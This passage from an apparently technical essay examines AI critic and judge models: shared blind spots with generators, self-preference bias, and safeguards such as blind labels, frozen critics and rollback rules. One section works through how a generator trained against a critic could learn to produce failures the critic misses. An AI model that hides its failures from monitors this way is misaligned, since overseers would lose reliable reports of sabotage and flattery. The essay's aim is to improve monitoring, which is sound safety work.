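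These results all come from models that produce answers, so we are only inferring that critics show the same effect. CriticGPT is partial evidence against this inference, because training on human ratings made it invent fewer bugs than ChatGPT. But its raters usually knew about at least one real bug and had to say whether each critique included an invented one. Reviewers who can't check a critique against the full transcript are in a position more like that of Wen and colleagues' reward models. Developers should therefore show the transcript to both the reviewers and the reward model, and reward comments that people have verified rather than comments that impressed them.

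### Shared blind spots and self-preference

A critic often comes from the same model family as the *generator*, the model whose outputs it criticises. OpenAI trained both CriticGPT and ChatGPT from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model. If the generator makes a chemistry error because it never learned the relevant fact, a critic with the same gap will probably miss it too.

Tayal and colleagues report that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the generator's blind spots, and that a separately trained critic improves reasoning. Using several copies of a model doesn't solve the problem, because models with the same biases tend to reach the same wrong conclusion. Outside evidence such as test results or a web search can reveal the missing fact, although the model may still misidentify the error.

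However, related models don't miss exactly the same errors. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether somebody had tampered with code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time.

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to score outputs from its own model or family higher than equally good outputs from other models. Suppose models A and B each fail 200 times in 10,000 outputs. A judge from another company catches 85% of both models' failures, but a judge from A's family catches 75% of A's failures and 85% of B's. Reviewers who read only the second judge's flags would confirm 150 failures for A and 170 for B, so A would wrongly look safer.

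Dietz cites experiments that found self-preference and warns that scores from a related judge can reflect whether an answer sounds like a language model's work. GPT-5's milder scores for several OpenAI models in the Petri pilot fit self-preference but don't prove it, because they could have been more accurate than the other judges' scores. Evaluators need blind human labels on outputs from both families to tell which explanation is right.

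The problem can get worse if developers train the generator to avoid the critic's flags. If training removes 90% of the 170 failures that the critic catches in the example pipeline, and none of the 30 it misses, the generator fails 47 times instead of 200. The critic catches only 17 of those 47 failures, so its sensitivity falls from 85% to 36% even though the critic hasn't changed.

Training could also teach the generator to produce some failures in forms the critic misses, instead of avoiding them. If this happened to a third of the 153 failures that disappeared from the flags, there would be 98 failures in total instead of 47, and the critic's sensitivity would be 17%. Reviewers would confirm 17 failures in either case, so only checking a sample of unflagged outputs could show which total was right.

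Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested a system that repeatedly revises its answers to satisfy a judge. When they withheld from the judge the material that the answers had to respect, the system ended up worse than it started at following instructions and answering questions. Its instruction following worsened with each round, and using a judge from a second model family didn't prevent this. The researchers, who work at the company Hosho, tested revision, not changes to a model's weights. Their result shows that following a judge's feedback can do lasting harm when the judge isn't given a requirement. Training a generator against a related critic would plausibly do the same, but that is an inference.

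### Safeguards and their costs

| Safeguard | What it guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Blind labels that never enter training | A critic that matches anchored reviewers and misses what they miss | Reviewers work without help, and the labels need replacing |
| A record of where each correction came from | Bad or unrepresentative corrections that nobody can identify later | Extra work from the first day |
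| A frozen copy of an earlier critic | Failures that a new critic stops reporting | Running two critics and reviewing their disagreements |
| Different reviewers for training and testing | A critic that learns one group's habits | More experts to hire and train |
| A rollback rule set in advance | Keeping a worse critic because it was expensive to train | Rejecting some good updates |

Blind labels are slow to produce when reviewers have to find flaws as well as give a verdict. CriticGPT's contractors typically needed 50 minutes per critique, and at that rate 100 blind critiques would take about 83 hours. The set needs outputs the critic didn't flag as well as ones it did. It should also include some planted flaws, because blind reviewers can still miss the same flaws as the critic.

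The record for each correction should include which version of the critic wrote the draft, the text before and after the edit, the reviewer's identity, and whether the reviewer saw the critique before deciding. It should also include the probability that the output was selected, which developers need to weight a random sample correctly. If developers later discover that one version of the critic invented a particular fault, they can find and remove the corrections that started from that version's drafts.

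Disagreements between a frozen critic and the new one show reviewers which cases to check. In the flattery and sabotage example, the old and new judges disagree on 40 failures. The new judge flags 10 more flattery failures but misses 30 sabotage failures that the old one flagged, which blind reviewers would recognise as a loss. Neither judge flags the other 70 sabotage failures, so this comparison can't replace a random sample. Developers also need their own copy of the old critic, since a provider can withdraw a hosted model. If they are training a generator, they should keep at least one critic from a different family out of that training, even though this means giving up its feedback.

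Separate reviewers matter because people favour their own work too. CriticGPT's contractors tended to rate their own critiques higher than independent raters did, so OpenAI didn't let them do so in the final evaluation. But the training and test raters still came from the same pool, so the preference for CriticGPT may partly reflect tastes that the reward model had learned. Judging whether a critique mentions a known planted bug depends much less on taste. A team with only four experts could assign two to training and two to testing, but it would have fewer training corrections and a noisier test.

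A rollback rule should set how much worse a new critic has to be before developers return to the old one. Suppose the two critics disagree on 16 of 100 failures in a blind test, and developers reject the new critic if it wins 5 or fewer of the 16. They would reject it about 10% of the time if the critics are equally good, and about 94% of the time if the new critic wins only 3 in 16 such disagreements on average. Developers should also limit the number of attempts, so that the test doesn't become tuning data.

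The rule should apply to each serious kind of failure separately. A new judge that catches more flattery could pass an overall test even if it no longer catches any sabotage. If the test includes 20 known sabotage failures, a judge that still catches 30% of such failures would miss all 20 less than once in a thousand tests, so missing all 20 is reason enough to go back to the old judge.
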